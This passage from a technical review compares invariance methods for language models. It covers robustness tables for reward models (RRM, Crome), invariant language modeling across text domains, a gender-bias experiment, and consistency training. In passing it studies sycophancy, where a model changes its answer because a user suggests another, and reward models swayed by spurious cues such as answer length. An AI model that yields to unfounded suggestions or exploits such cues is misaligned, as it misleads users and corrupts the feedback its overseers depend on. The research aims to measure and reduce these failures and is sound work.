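| Ordinary | 80.61% | 59.97% | 20.64 |
| RRM | 82.53% | 64.68% | 17.85 |
| Crome | 85.15% | 67.90% | 17.25 |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM was already there on the original examples. All three models are still far from invariant, since changes that should not matter lower each model's score by at least 17 points.

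Ties helped Crome more than they helped RRM. Every version of Crome with ties was more robust than the version without them. Ties between an answer and its paraphrase were not the best kind on either benchmark, which fits the concern that paraphrases change content.

### Kinds of text as environments

Text often divides naturally into domains, such as news, encyclopaedias and film subtitles. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) uses these domains as environments for Ahuja and colleagues' game version of IRM. The main body of the language model is the representation, and each domain's classifier is a separate final layer, or *head*. In each turn of the game, the algorithm updates the shared body and one head.

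They continued training two small models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which predict missing words. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when the model gives the missing word a higher probability.

The first experiment used two training domains, clean Wikipedia articles and the full HTML code of Wikipedia pages. On new clean articles, DistilBERT's perplexity was 4.43 with the invariant method and 4.71 with ordinary training. This suggests that the method resists noise in one training domain, but the test articles came from the clean training domain rather than a new one.

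The second experiment resembles Colored MNIST. Peyrard and colleagues swapped the gendered words in part of a text collection, so that any link between, say, doctors and "he" was reversed there. If s is a model's relative preference for the female word in a pair, its bias is

1 − H(s),

where H is the binary entropy. A model that gives "he" 90% and "she" 10% has a bias of 0.53, and one with no preference has a bias of 0. Ordinary training removed most of the bias only when the original and swapped parts were about equally large. The invariant method did as well when the swapped part was a tenth the size of the other. This is a real advantage over balancing the data, but someone still had to know which words to swap.

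The third experiment used natural domains. Peyrard and colleagues trained on 11 of the domains in The Pile, a large text collection, and tested on 9 others. The last column shows the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Training of DistilBERT | Perplexity, familiar domains | Perplexity, new domains | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.02 | 31.52 | 72.12 |
| Separate heads, each predicting alone | 22.73 | 31.16 | 72.22 |
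| Averaged heads, all updated together | 22.31 | 32.80 | 72.34 |
| Invariant | 20.25 | 30.32 | 72.45 |

The invariant method is best in every column, but it lowered perplexity by 22% on familiar domains and only 4% on new ones. If it worked mainly by discarding features that fail in other domains, one would expect the larger drop on new domains. Peyrard and colleagues suggest that the Pile's domains may not be the right environments for the GLUE tasks. There may also be too few domains, as in the image benchmarks.

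*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) questions whether the game can learn an invariant predictor when every environment has its own head, and adds a constraint that forces the heads to agree. That paper is not about text. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2025 method that uses MMD, the measure of distance between distributions used in domain matching, to make reward models insensitive to spurious factors specified in advance.

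### When the cue matters

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much. For instance, a user's opinion is sometimes good evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and the user, who is right 80% of the time on such questions, suggests B. The probability of B rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%, but a model trained to repeat its clean answer would still choose A. If the user were only guessing, A would be the right choice.

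Consistency training can't teach a model to distinguish these cases, because its target is always the clean answer. The published tests would hardly reveal this failure. Irpan and colleagues measure accuracy either without a suggestion or with a wrong one. Chua and colleagues ask "Are you sure?" only after a correct answer, so a model that never reconsidered anything would get a perfect score, even though in ordinary use the question often follows a mistake.

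The gender experiment has a similar gap. In "___ is the best doctor, she is great", an invariant model should still use "she" to predict the missing pronoun. Peyrard and colleagues left sentences with several gendered words out of the bias test to avoid penalising models for using that information. They report that overall perplexity did not get worse, which is reassuring but does not measure performance on these sentences separately.

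Length can also matter, because a longer answer may include a necessary step or warning. A reward model that ignores length should still score an answer lower when that content is missing, and failing to do so would be excessive invariance. Detecting excessive invariance requires pairs in which the cue changes the correct answer, such as a suggestion from a user who has information the model lacks.
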